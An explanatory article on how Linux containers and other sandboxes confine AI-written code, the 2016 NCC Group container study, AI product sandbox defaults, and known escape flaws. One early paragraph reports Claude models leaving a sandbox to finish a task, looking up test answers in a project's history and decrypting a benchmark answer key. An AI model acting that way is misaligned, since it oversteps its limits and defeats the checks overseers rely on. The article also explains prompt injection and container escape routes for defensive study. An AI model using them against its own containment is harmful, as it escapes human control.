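# Sandbox escapes and the limits of software sandboxes for AI-run code

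## What is a sandbox, and why is AI-run code put in one?

A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep the code inside it from affecting anything outside. Programmers use sandboxes to run software they have no reason to trust, such as a suspected virus or a program from a stranger. Code that language models write now belongs in the same category, and developers most often sandbox it in a Linux container.

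A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a program whose tests fail. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools. This one reads the program's files, downloads the packages (code written by other people) that the program depends on, changes a few lines, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. It may do this on the developer's laptop, which also holds saved passwords and files from other projects, or on a server that is doing work for other customers at the same time. No person has read most of the code that runs during the job. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers who build agents, such code can reach the files, credentials and network available to its environment. On an unprotected laptop, that means everything the developer's own account can reach.

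### Why the code may do harm

The simplest reason to sandbox AI-run code is that mistakes can do damage. When OpenAI's researchers first had to run model-written programs in bulk, they wrote in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that one reason for caution was that such programs are often incorrect. A faulty clean-up command, for example, can delete the wrong folder. Users make mistakes too. In *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists as a risk that a user may carelessly tell an agent to run a destructive command.

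Prompt injection is text in a file or web page that an AI agent reads and obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. It works because the user's request and the file's contents both reach the model as text, and the model has no sure way to tell them apart. In the repair job, the text might sit in the description file of a downloaded package. A malware check would not catch it, because the file contains no malicious program. *SandboxEval*, a 2025 paper on testing sandboxes, argues that attackers could manipulate a model into compromising the system it runs on, and that the risk grows once agents generate and execute code on their own.

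Training reduces this danger but does not remove it, especially when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reports that attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that the attacker adapted along the way.

An agent sometimes pursues its assigned task past the limits its user had in mind. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise the benchmark they were taking and decrypt its answer key. Nobody had asked for any of this, and no attacker was involved. Anthropic's engineers also observe that better models make fewer plain errors but are more skilled at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. If they are right, then as models improve, sandboxes will be needed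 less to contain plain errors and more to contain agents that overstep their limits.

A coding agent also starts with the ability to run code on a machine. An outside attacker has to gain that ability by exploiting a flaw in a network-facing program, stealing a password or deceiving an employee, and much of computer security consists of preventing this. The owner grants the agent that ability on purpose, because it cannot test a fix without running code. The sandbox therefore has to serve as the first barrier, whereas in an ordinary network it would be a second or third.

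An alternative to a sandbox is to ask a person to approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began this way, and users approved roughly 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's records. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless, but Anthropic also says that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. A second model can review the actions instead, and Anthropic's version catches about 83% of those that overstep the agent's task. Because it misses the rest, there is still a case for a boundary that doesn't depend on a person or model judging each action. Such a boundary also reduces the work of reviewing, since permission requests fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code.

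### The kernel, system calls and root

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes (running programs). The processor stops ordinary programs from using the disk or network card directly, so they have to make a system call, a numbered request to the kernel to do something such as open a file, start another process or send data over the network. Linux has around 400 system calls (Kerrisk, 2023, *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*), and most programs use only a small fraction of them. Each one is a possible way to attack the kernel, so system calls make up much of a sandbox's attack surface, which is all the interfaces through which code inside the sandbox can reach software outside it.

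Before the kernel carries out a process's request, it checks whether the user account behind the process has the right to make it. The exception is root, the account with user ID 0, whose processes traditionally bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, according to the *capabilities(7)* page of the Linux reference manual. Attackers who already have some access to a machine therefore usually try to become root. A container also has to deal with root somehow, because much software expects to run as root.

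### How Linux builds a container

A container is a group of processes with its own restricted view of the machine. It shares the kernel of its host, which is the machine and operating system it runs on. Tools such as Docker build containers from separate kernel features. Six of these features are relevant here, and a 2016 study by the security firm NCC Group examined how secure they are.

**Namespaces** limit what a process can see. According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy of it. Linux has eight types, including one for the file tree, one for the network and one for process numbers. The process-number namespace prevents a runaway test script in a container from stopping the host's own programs, because those programs have no process numbers inside the container. Some resources have no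 namespace. For example, the time namespace covers the clocks that count from start-up but not the date, so all containers on a host share the same date.

**Control groups** limit how much of a machine's resources a process can use. If a test gets stuck in an endless loop and keeps claiming memory, a control group with a memory limit stops it before the whole machine stalls. According to Docker's security documentation, control groups don't prevent one container from accessing another's data.

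**Capabilities** split the power of root into pieces that an administrator can grant one by one. Docker gives a container only a short list of them, so root inside the container cannot load a module, a piece of code that becomes part of the kernel. But one capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations that the Linux man-pages describe it as plausibly "the new root", and a container that receives it regains much of the power that capabilities were meant to restrict.

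**Seccomp**, short for secure computing, filters system calls. Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, and Docker publishes a reason for each important one. The filter blocks rebooting the host, setting the clock (because the date has no namespace), and io_uring, a family of calls for fast input and output whose flaws can let code break out of containers. It leaves well over 200 calls open because ordinary software would fail without them, and Docker describes it as only "moderately protective". The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It describes seccomp as a tool for sandbox developers, who are expected to combine it with others.

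**User namespaces** let a process be root inside the container and an ordinary user outside it, as the Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)* describes. If such a process escapes, it lacks root's rights on the host and cannot, for example, read the host's protected password file. Docker has supported user namespaces since version 1.10 but leaves them off by default, so root in a standard Docker container also has user ID 0 on the host, and the other layers must restrict what it can do.

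User namespaces strengthen the containers that use them, but they also give every unprivileged program on the host more of the kernel to attack. Since Linux 3.8, any user can create a user namespace and, inside it, make system calls that Linux once reserved for root. In a list of past kernel flaws, Docker attributes more than a dozen to this change and says it hugely increased the attack surface.

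**Mandatory access control** adds rules that an administrator sets and a file's owner cannot waive. Ordinary permissions let the owner decide who may read a file, but under a mandatory system the kernel also checks the administrator's rules and can refuse a request that ordinary permissions would allow. AppArmor and SELinux are the best-known such systems on Linux. Since release 24.04, the standard AppArmor policy in Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has prevented programs from creating user namespaces without special permission, which closes off the extra attack surface just described. The rule also affects sandboxes that need user namespaces, including Claude Code's. Anthropic therefore tells Ubuntu users to write an exception that covers the tool that creates the namespaces but not the commands it then confines.

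### One file request, from the container to the kernel and back

To see how these layers work, suppose a test in the container needs to read a settings file. The test makes a system call to open the file, and the processor switches from running the test's code to running the kernel's.

The seccomp filter checks the call first. It can read the call's number and direct arguments, but not the file name, which is stored elsewhere in memory. Linux's developers imposed this limit so that a program could not change the name between the check and its use. The filter can therefore block programs from opening any files at all, but it can't block access to one particular file. It lets the call through because almost every program needs to open files to work.

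Next, the kernel looks up the name in the container's own file tree. If a process asks for the system's password file, it gets the container's copy, or nothing if the container has none. The kernel then compares the process's user ID, after any translation through a user namespace, with the file's permissions. A process with the capability CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE skips this comparison, but the risk is smaller if the file tree contains only the container's files. Finally, the kernel applies the AppArmor or SELinux rules, if the host uses them.

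Once every check has passed, the kernel opens the file. The program then makes a second call to read it. The kernel fetches the data from the disk, counts the memory against the container's control group and copies the contents back to the program, which continues running as if it were the only one on the computer.

The request went to the host's kernel, not a separate one. The kernel code that looked up the name, checked the permissions and fetched the data runs with full control of the machine. If that code has a bug that a carefully built request can trigger, the program in the container may be able to make the kernel act on its behalf, and the kernel enforces all six protections described above.

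### Escapes, patches and zero-days

An escape happens when code in a sandbox reads, changes or controls the host in a way the sandbox was meant to prevent. Reading a single off-limits host file counts as an escape, as does taking over the kernel.

When a software flaw makes an escape possible, the remedy is a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. A patch protects only the machines that have it installed. A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits before a fix exists, so even a fully patched machine is exposed. Hardening can still help, by removing privileges, features and access that the confined code does not need. For example, if a filter blocks a system call, an attacker can't use that call to exploit a flaw in the code behind it, whether or not the flaw is known.

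Docker also argues that its standard settings probably stop unknown flaws as well as they stop known ones. Its evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because its list contains flaws that researchers found and disclosed, and the company itself expects unreported ones to far outnumber them. The filter also did not originally cover everything. It now blocks one route into the kernel's cryptographic code, and Docker cites a specific flaw, CVE-2026-31431, as the reason. Hardening reduces the number of flaws that matter, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

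The danger of a kernel flaw depends on what the sandbox shares with the host. A container shares the host's kernel, so a single serious kernel flaw can be enough to allow an escape. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The software that creates VMs, called a hypervisor, uses the processor's help to keep them separate from the host and from each other. A physically separate computer shares neither kernel nor processor with the system it is meant to protect. If it also has no network connection to less trusted systems, it has an air gap.

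### From the 2021 Codex paper to the defaults of 2026

OpenAI's researchers had to choose among such options in 2021, when they tested Codex, an early code-writing model. (OpenAI now uses the same name for its coding agent.) They scored the model by running its programs against tests, and they wanted a sandbox that would stop those programs from altering the host, remaining on it permanently, reading sensitive resources or sending data out.

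*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* notes that container software such as Docker can share the host's resources with a container, which a malicious program could use to compromise the host. The researchers therefore chose gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel to answer the container's system calls. They also used firewall rules to block all network connections except those the experiment needed.

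The researchers in 2021 could be this strict because the programs only had to pass a test. A coding agent in 2026 works on a person's real files, often on that person's own computer, and is of little use without them. Its makers have had to decide how much access the sandbox allows, and their choices vary between products.

| Product | What confines the code | What the code can reach by default |
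|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Sandbox of the operating system, switched on | Can change files in the project folder; no network |
| Codex in the cloud | Container on servers that OpenAI manages | The project; no network once the agent starts work |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Sandbox of the operating system, switched off until the user enables it | Without the sandbox, whatever the permission rules and the user allow |
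| claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files; nothing on the user's computer |
| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder that the user selects; approved network addresses |

The two coding agents use much the same sandboxing tools on a personal computer, but with different settings. On a Mac, both use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in framework. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a small tool that builds a container-like enclosure out of namespaces, and Codex adds a seccomp filter. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with its sandbox on and must ask before it edits files outside the project or uses the network. In the cloud version, OpenAI also removes passwords and keys from the environment before the agent starts, so the agent can't leak them. Users can switch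 all of this off with one option, which OpenAI labels dangerous and does not recommend.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. When on, it covers shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) but not the agent's own tools for reading and editing files, or the add-on programs that connect it to other services. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a built-in Linux environment, and commands run outside that environment are unconfined. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox instead of stopping. It may also rerun a command outside the sandbox if the command fails inside it, though in most modes the user or a reviewing model must approve this first. Administrators can disable both behaviours in the settings, and an organisation that relies on the sandbox needs to check that someone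 has done so.

Cowork has the strongest boundary of Anthropic's products on a personal computer because of who uses it. Programmers can often judge whether a command is safe to approve. Anthropic did not expect office workers to do the same, so it decided they needed a boundary that stays on without their help.

Buyers can rarely compare products at this level of detail. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, complained that few makers document their sandboxes thoroughly, so users can't tell how far to trust them, and welcomed Anthropic's account for that reason. OpenAI advises developers who build their own agents to use isolated computing, such as virtual machines, with separate environments for any users or jobs that must not share data.

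## What did the 2016 NCC Group study find about Linux containers?

Aaron Grattafiori, a technical director at the security firm NCC Group, wrote *Understanding and Hardening Linux Containers* (2016) when companies were adopting containers quickly and little public research existed on securing them. Google was reportedly starting about two billion containers a week. Grattafiori assesses how well containers isolate code and advises administrators on strengthening them. He concludes that nearly every Linux program should run in a container or a similar sandbox, but that containers isolate less well than virtual machines and are the wrong choice when security is the top priority.

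The study is a review, not an experiment. It describes the kernel features that make up a container, lists past flaws in them, and compares the default settings of the container tools LXC, Docker and rkt. It also draws on what NCC Group's consultants had seen while testing clients' systems. It identifies weaknesses but gives no figures for how often containers fail, so readers can't use it to estimate how likely an escape is.

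Six of Grattafiori's colleagues at NCC Group reviewed the text. One of them, Jesse Hertz, published a companion paper of hands-on tests, *Abusing Privileged and Unprivileged Linux Containers* (2016). Nathan McCauley of Docker's security team and two of Grattafiori's friends also commented on a draft. Grattafiori released version 1.1, with minor fixes, on 29 June 2016, and warned readers that details would quickly become outdated.

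### The ranking: separate machines, virtual machines, containers

Grattafiori ranks physically separate servers first for isolation, virtual machines second and containers last. He writes that containers "will always be fundamentally less secure" than virtual machines.

His argument depends on how much software the confined code can reach. Code in a container can call the host's kernel directly, while code in a virtual machine has a much smaller attack surface because it reaches the host only through the hypervisor and some simulated devices, such as disks and network cards. The study quotes the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska, who considers even the worst hypervisors better at isolation than Linux or Windows because their interfaces are so much smaller.

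Hypervisors also have flaws, which is why virtual machines rank below separate computers. The study lists flaws in simulated devices, including a floppy disk controller, and in products from VMware and Microsoft. Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system, had mocked the belief that programmers who can't write a secure operating system could write a secure hypervisor. Grattafiori is less pessimistic and calls escapes from virtual machines difficult and rare.

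Despite this ranking, some containers may be safer than some virtual machines. According to the study, virtual machines in a large organisation tend to end up with different versions and configurations, and some miss their patches. Each one also usually holds a whole operating system, whose programs need their own protection, while a container can hold one program and the few files it uses.

### Why containers come last

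The main reason is the shared kernel. Of the roughly 400 system calls in Linux, the study lists eight whose flaws had let users gain rights they should not have had, most recently in 2016. A single call can also reach a lot of code. For example, a program requesting a network connection can choose among many protocols, including ones hardly anyone still uses, such as AppleTalk. Linux could load the code for these on request, so a program without special rights could reach old, neglected code that the host's owner had never knowingly used. Several public attacks worked this way.

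Grattafiori also criticises the kernel's developers and accuses their leader, Linus Torvalds, of treating security bugs as less important than ordinary ones. He advises administrators to assume that the kernel has undiscovered flaws and to limit how much of it a container can reach. An attacker who takes over the kernel also compromises every container on the machine.

Root is another weakness, since in a container without a user namespace it is also root on the host. The study calls such a container "privileged" and one with a user namespace "unprivileged". (Docker also uses "privileged" for an option that switches off nearly all of a container's protections, which Grattafiori says to avoid at all costs.)

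In a privileged container, one leftover capability can be enough for an escape. In 2014 a researcher showed that code in a Docker container could open any file on the host. Hertz explains that Docker had left in place a capability that let a process open files by an internal number, bypassing the container's own file tree. Docker fixed this by removing the capability, and later also blocked the system call involved with seccomp.

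Namespaces also had gaps. In 2016 they did not cover the system time, the kernel's log, its store of encryption keys, or several per-user resource limits. The most dangerous gap involved /proc and /sys, two sets of special files that expose information about the machine and allow kernel settings to be changed. Many of these settings apply to the whole host. Some name a helper program that the kernel runs as root, so a container that could change them could run any program as root on the host. LXC and Docker prevented this with read-only files and AppArmor rules. Making the files read-only did not work in rkt, because its containers kept the CAP_SYS_ADMIN capability, which let root make the files writable again.

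Other weaknesses came from settings that favoured convenience. All three tools connected a host's containers to one virtual network switch, so the containers could reach each other and any service on the host that accepted connections from everywhere. The tools typically set no limits on memory or processor time. Docker's background service ran as root, so anyone who could send it commands could take over the host. Some administrators still gave containers access to it for monitoring or management. Grattafiori advises treating almost any such access as a full escape.

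### The defaults of LXC, Docker and rkt

LXC containers usually behave like complete Linux systems, while Docker and, to a lesser extent, CoreOS's rkt are meant to package a single application. The table gives the study's main ratings of the protections that each tool applied by default. "On" means that the tool applied the protection, "strong" that it applied the most secure configuration, and "weak" that it applied a less secure one.

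| Protection | LXC 2.0 | Docker 1.11 | rkt 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespaces | On | Optional | Experimental |
| Removal of root's capabilities | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Limits on /proc and /sys | On | On | Weak |
| Control groups | On | On | Weak |
| Seccomp filter | Weak | Strong | Optional |
| AppArmor | Strong | Strong | Not possible |
| SELinux | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Isolation by a hypervisor | Coming soon | Coming soon | Optional |
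| Signed container images | On | Strong | On |

Docker had the strongest settings overall but left user namespaces off. LXC used them by default only when an ordinary user created the container. Containers that root created had no user namespace, relied heavily on AppArmor, and kept many of root's powers, since a container that acts as a complete system needs more of them. Ordinary rkt containers had the weakest protection, but rkt was the only one of the three that could already start a container inside a small virtual machine.

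Docker came out best in the comparison, and a member of its security team read the draft. Anyone could check the settings that the ratings describe, so this is no reason to dismiss the results.

The study contradicts itself about Docker's seccomp filter. Some passages describe an allowlist that is on by default, while others describe a blocklist or a filter that users have to switch on. Hertz clears up part of this by explaining that Docker 1.10 applied the filter on Ubuntu 15.10 but not on the older and widely used 14.04, and that Docker 1.11.1 applied it on both.

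An allowlist filter blocks every call it doesn't name, including calls that developers add to Linux later, while a blocklist lets those calls through. LXC used a short blocklist, and Hertz noticed that it stopped the call for replacing the running kernel but not a newer variant of the same call.

### What the study recommends

Most of the advice is about limiting what a container includes and can do. Administrators should remove every capability the program does not need, filter system calls with an allowlist, apply AppArmor or SELinux, and turn on user namespaces. They should run one application per container, build it from a small image (the set of files a container starts from), and make its files read-only where possible.

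Grattafiori recommends updating the kernel promptly, building a custom version without unneeded features, and applying grsecurity, a set of patches that make kernel flaws harder to exploit. The stable version of grsecurity was already hard to get, because its developers had restricted it to sponsors and paying customers after a dispute with companies that used the patches.

Firewall rules should stop containers from reaching the host's services or each other. They should also block a special address where cloud machines can fetch information about themselves, sometimes including passwords or keys. Passwords and keys should not be in a container's source code or environment variables (settings that a program passes to every program it starts), because they leak easily from there.

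The study also advises against putting containers with different owners or levels of trust on the same host. Where efficiency is not a major concern, it suggests running one container per virtual machine, so that an attacker who escapes the container still has to get past the hypervisor. It recommends that organisations plan for failure by asking what a malicious container could do on its host, and what an attacker could reach in the network after taking over that host.

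Some of this advice is hard to apply to an AI agent. Grattafiori warns against including interpreters for languages such as Python and Perl, because they give an intruder tools for building an attack, but a coding agent needs interpreters to do its work. He also treats getting into the container as an attacker's first hurdle and a well-written application as the first line of defence, but an agent starts inside the container.

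### Where containers are enough, and where they are not

In the first part of the study's conclusion, Grattafiori sees "little excuse" for running a Linux program without a container or some lighter form of confinement. Even default settings make an attack take more time and effort, and they place very little burden on the user.

In the second half, he compares containers with stronger kinds of isolation. If security is the utmost concern, he writes, "containers are not what should be used". For organisations that must balance security against cost and speed, he recommends combining physical separation, virtual machines and containers, with boundaries set by how much each part of the system can be trusted. He gives no test for deciding when security matters enough to rule containers out.

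### What Hertz's tests added

Hertz attacked standard installations of LXC and Docker on Ubuntu 14.04. The LXC containers in the main tests had user namespaces and a seccomp filter. The Docker 1.10 containers had neither.

Hertz first found an escape from privileged LXC containers, which have no user namespace. LXC had left root a capability for controlling hardware directly, so a process in the container could send commands to the host's hard disk and bypass the kernel's file permissions. LXC's developers removed the capability, added AppArmor rules, and publicly warned that they did not consider privileged containers secure. They also told Hertz that a process with debugging rights could change another process's system call after the seccomp filter had approved it, a hole they considered unfixable at the time. Docker avoided both problems by withholding the hardware capability and blocking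 debugging inside containers.

Unprivileged containers were more secure, but Hertz still found weaknesses in them. One file in /proc exposed a list of every process on the host, including those in other containers, though it didn't give an attacker control. Docker patched this leak after Hertz reported it. Containers could also impersonate each other on the shared network switch and intercept each other's traffic, even when an administrator had forbidden direct connections between them. Docker advised users to remove the capability for sending raw network packets, while LXC's developers suggested, among other things, a separate switch for each container.

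The most disruptive weakness involved resource limits. By default, root in every unprivileged container mapped to the same user account on the host. The kernel counts some limits per user, so one container could use up the allowance for all the others. When Hertz started as many processes as the limit allowed, the whole LXC host went down. The same test stopped every Docker container, but the Docker host stayed up. Linux 4.3 had recently added a per-container limit on processes, which Hertz expected to make this easier to prevent.

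Hertz concluded that both tools could isolate hostile programs reasonably well, but only with careful configuration, especially where several customers share a machine. In a comment on *Hertz* (2016), a notice of the paper on the Linux news site LWN, grsecurity's lead developer, Brad Spengler, wrote that most of the problems came from bad defaults and that the paper hardly covered attacks on the kernel itself. A Red Hat employee objected that the paper ignored SELinux. Hertz replied that almost every container system they had tested for clients used LXC or Docker on Ubuntu or Debian, with AppArmor.

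The paper is therefore good evidence about typical installations of 2016, and better settings could fix most of the problems it found. Flaws in the kernel's own code are harder to deal with, and the paper adds little about them beyond Grattafiori's review.

### Which findings still hold in 2026?

Docker has continued to close gaps that the study described. In May 2026, a test release of Docker 29.5 gave each container its own time namespace by default, on kernels that support it. This closes only part of the gap, since containers still share the host's date.

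Docker also took ten years to deal fully with old network protocols. According to Docker's *release notes* (2026), version 29.10.0, released on 16 November 2026, blocks obsolete types of network connection in the default AppArmor and seccomp rules. In September, version 29.8.0 had closed an older 32-bit route that let a container contact virtual machines on its host. The study had warned about obsolete protocols in general terms, and administrators who followed its advice to remove unneeded protocols from the kernel would have been protected long before Docker changed its defaults.

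The Docker daemon no longer has to run as root. Docker introduced a "rootless mode" in version 19.03 and stopped calling it experimental in 20.10. This mode runs both the daemon and its containers inside a user namespace, so someone who takes over the daemon does not automatically control the host. But users have to set it up separately, and in a standard installation the daemon still runs as root. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* points out that turning on user namespaces for the containers alone doesn't change that.

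User namespaces are still off by default in Docker, as they were in 2016. They are also off by default in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines. Kubernetes (2025) announced that version 1.33 had user namespaces "enabled by default", but this meant only that administrators no longer had to switch on an experimental feature before using them. Kubernetes (2026) declared them ready for general use in version 1.36, but each pod, a group of containers that run together, still has to request one. An organisation that relies on the phrase "enabled by default" may therefore be running its containers without them.

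The software that manages containers also still has flaws. The study described several cases from 2014 and 2015 in which Docker carelessly handled files from a malicious image and let them alter the host. On 24 November 2026, Docker fixed a related flaw that let files being copied into a container change a directory on the host. The study's main objection to containers is that they share the host's kernel, and changing the default settings does not alter that.

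### Do user namespaces reduce risk or add to it?

The study recommends user namespaces but also documents the trouble they had caused. Grattafiori argues that they reduce or remove many of the threats from /proc and /sys, because root in the container has no special rights over the host's files. Hertz gives the example of the 2014 technique for opening any file on the host, which fails in an unprivileged container because the kernel checks whether the process holds the necessary capability on the host, not just in its own namespace. More recently, Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* reports that several flaws rated "high" or "critical" were not exploitable when user namespaces were active.

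The argument against user namespaces is that they expose extra attack surface to ordinary users. For example, a process that creates its own user namespace gains the capability to manage networks inside it, which lets the process send requests to complicated code that developers had expected only root to use. The study lists sixteen flaws from 2013 to 2016 that involved namespaces, most of them user namespaces. In January 2016 Kees Cook, a kernel developer who works on security, saw "no end in sight" to such flaws and proposed a setting to let administrators turn user namespaces off. Other kernel developers objected. Grsecurity and the security-focused system Subgraph OS had already disabled user namespaces for ordinary users.

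Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying who creates the namespace. When Docker creates one for a container, security improves because the code inside loses its rights over the host, but untrusted code that can create its own namespace gains new ways to attack the kernel. Grattafiori observes that the flaws often mattered on machines that ran no containers, where the feature was available to everyone but protected nothing.

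A host can allow the first use and forbid the second, as Ubuntu's AppArmor policy does. Docker's rootless mode therefore needs an exception on Ubuntu. According to Docker's *Troubleshooting*, Ubuntu supplies it if the user installs Docker from the standard package. On a machine that runs an agent's code, this means using a user namespace for the container while preventing the code inside from creating more.

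Some risk remains even with user namespaces, because root inside the container may still hold capabilities over its own namespace, and these can expose kernel code that an ordinary process could not reach. Grattafiori therefore advises combining user namespaces with AppArmor or SELinux and a seccomp filter. A user namespace also offers little protection against an attacker who controls the kernel, since the kernel enforces it.

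## Why do container escapes happen?

Container escapes have three main causes. The operator (whoever sets up and runs the container) may have given it powers that amount to control of the host. The software that starts and manages containers may have a flaw, or the kernel, which the container shares with the host, may have one. Operators can correct their own settings at once, but for flaws in the code they need a fix from the software's maintainers or the kernel's developers, which they then have to install.

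### Settings that give a container too much power

A setting can allow an escape even when all the software works as its developers intended. Suppose a team wants its coding agent to build and test container images. The quickest way is to let the agent's container send commands to the host's Docker daemon. The daemon will then start any container the agent requests, including one with access to all the host's files. A 2019 talk at the Black Hat security conference listed this kind of access under "weak deployment", separately from escapes through software flaws.

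The threat model for containerd, a program that manages containers for Docker and Kubernetes, sets out which attacks its developers defend against. It equates access to containerd's control channel with being root, and treats anything an authorised user does through that channel as intended. The developers promise to stop a container from gaining more privileges than Kubernetes requested for it. But if an administrator requests too many, the host is exposed even though containerd is working correctly, so a patch won't fix the problem.

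Giving a container extra privileges can also remove its protection against kernel flaws. Docker lists kernel flaws that its containers withstood, but the list applies only to containers without extra capabilities or the "privileged" option. For example, code in a standard container could not exploit several memory flaws from 2016, because Docker withholds the capability for managing networks. An operator who added that capability, perhaps to make a network tool work, would have exposed the host to all of them.

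Operators can correct a bad setting without waiting for anyone, but they have to find it themselves. Nobody issues security notices about one company's settings, and software updates usually don't change them.

### Flaws in the software that starts containers

A container runtime is software that sets up a container's namespaces, limits and filters, then starts the program inside. Docker, containerd and Kubernetes commonly use a runtime called runc. In a standard installation, runc has root privileges on the host, which it needs to build the container. While it still has those privileges, it also handles files from the container, which an attacker may have written. An escape becomes possible if runc wrongly treats one of those files as safe.

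**The 2019 runc flaw.** Sarai (2019), a runc maintainer, announced in *CVE-2019-5736* a flaw in every version of runc, which Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski had reported. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known flaw.) The design relied on code in a container being unable to reach the runc program itself, but runc briefly ran inside the container whenever it started a process there. Malicious code could use that moment to overwrite runc's program file on the host, and the attacker's code then ran on the host as root.

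An administrator could trigger the attack by starting a malicious image, or by running any command as root in a container that the attacker had already altered. The second case resembles how many coding agents work, with their tools running command after command in one container that stays open.

The maintainers released a fix on 11 February 2019 that made runc copy itself before entering a container, so that code inside could no longer reach the original. LXC and Apache Mesos, which also run containers, had similar flaws. Docker's usual AppArmor rules did not stop the attack, but correctly configured user namespaces did. Dragon Sector (2019), the discoverers' account, points out that Docker was not marketed as sandboxing software, although its default settings were meant to protect the host.

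*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three more flaws in runc on 5 November 2025. Each could let a malicious container change the host's settings through the special files in /proc.

- **CVE-2025-31133** affected the way runc hides sensitive files. It covers each one with an empty device file from the container, and it assumed that this file was genuine. A malicious image could substitute a link to another file, and runc would then make that file writable.
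- **CVE-2025-52565** was a similar mistake in the way runc set up the container's console.
- **CVE-2025-52881** affected AppArmor and SELinux. To apply their rules to a container, runc writes to a file in /proc. It checked that the destination was in /proc, but not that it was the right file. An attacker could redirect the write so that the rules never took effect, or so that it changed a dangerous setting on the host.

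The maintainers fixed all three with more than twenty patches. CVE-2025-52881 bypassed a 2019 fix that Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) describes as incomplete. Sarai writes that the maintainers had known such an attack was possible and had discussed it at conferences. They were still working on a more thorough defence when researchers reported the flaw.

User namespaces blocked attacks on the file-hiding and console flaws, as did running the container's programs as an ordinary user. AppArmor's usual rules stopped one of these attacks and SELinux's stopped the other, but an attacker could use CVE-2025-52881 to bypass both systems. To protect against that flaw, Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself lacks root privileges on the host.

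All three attacks required the attacker to influence how a container started, through a malicious image or a Dockerfile (a recipe for building an image). An agent confined to a container that someone else had started safely could not have used them, but an agent allowed to build images from Dockerfiles it had downloaded might have been able to.

Sarai calls the flaws "very easy-to-make", and two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar ones. LXC appeared to have similar bugs, but its developers did not count them as security flaws, because they consider any container without a user namespace insecure.

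Many AI programs need a graphics processor (GPU), and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects containers to the GPUs on their host. The security company Wiz found a flaw in the toolkit and described it in a report, *NVIDIAScape*. Each time a container that uses a GPU starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with high privileges. The helper accepted environment variables from the container's image, on the assumption that they were harmless. An attacker could use one to make the helper load malicious code, which gave the attacker root control of the host.

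The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was most dangerous for cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. According to Wiz, one malicious customer could have stolen or altered the data and models of every other customer on the same machine. The attack arrived in the container image, so the host did not have to be reachable from the internet.

Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw. Anyone who could not update at once could switch off the vulnerable feature. The flaw also affected NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes systems. Wiz gives 25.3.1 as the last affected version of the GPU Operator, while NVIDIA's entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266*, gives 25.3.0.

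Wiz had found a similar flaw in the toolkit the year before. It recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, wherever customers share hardware. Wiz sells cloud security products, so it benefits from such warnings, but both flaws were real, and NVIDIA acknowledged the later one. AI workloads can carry extra risk because a container that uses a GPU depends on privileged software, such as this toolkit, that an ordinary container doesn't need.

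### Flaws in the shared kernel

The kernel enforces a container's limits, so a kernel flaw can let code escape even if the operator configured the container well and the runtime started it correctly.

To save memory, the Linux kernel lets programs share one copy of a file. If a program wants to change its own private version, the kernel is supposed to make a separate copy first, which is called copy-on-write, or COW. The Dirty COW bug let a program use precise timing to make the kernel write to the shared original instead (Corbet, 2016, *Dirty COW and clean commit messages*). The design relied on the copy always being ready before a write happened. Because this could fail, an ordinary user could alter files that they had permission only to read.

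Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) was a flaw in essentially every Linux system. Linus Torvalds had tried to fix it eleven years earlier, but a later change undid the fix. According to Softpedia's *Dirty COW flaw existed in Linux kernel for 9 years*, an attacker had already used this zero-day against a website run by Oester, who helped discover it.

*Dirty COW Vulnerability*, from the container security vendor Aqua Security, tested whether containers would stop a Dirty COW attack. The researchers gave a container read-only access to a folder on the host and ran a public exploit inside the container as an ordinary user. The exploit changed a protected file in that folder, even with user namespaces turned on. This was an escape because the container changed host data it was only allowed to read, but the test did not show a takeover of the whole host. SecurityWeek reported that another company, Paranoid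 Software, used a different method and also found that containers did not stop attacks using the flaw. Docker lists Dirty COW among the flaws that its default settings did not block, though they gave partial protection on some systems.

*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes a more recent flaw, CVE-2026-31431. Linux keeps recently used files in a memory store called the page cache, which all containers on a host share. The flaw let an ordinary program change the cached version of any file it could read. Other programs on the host, including those in other containers, then used the altered version. The file on the disk stayed the same, so security tools that check only the disk would miss the change.

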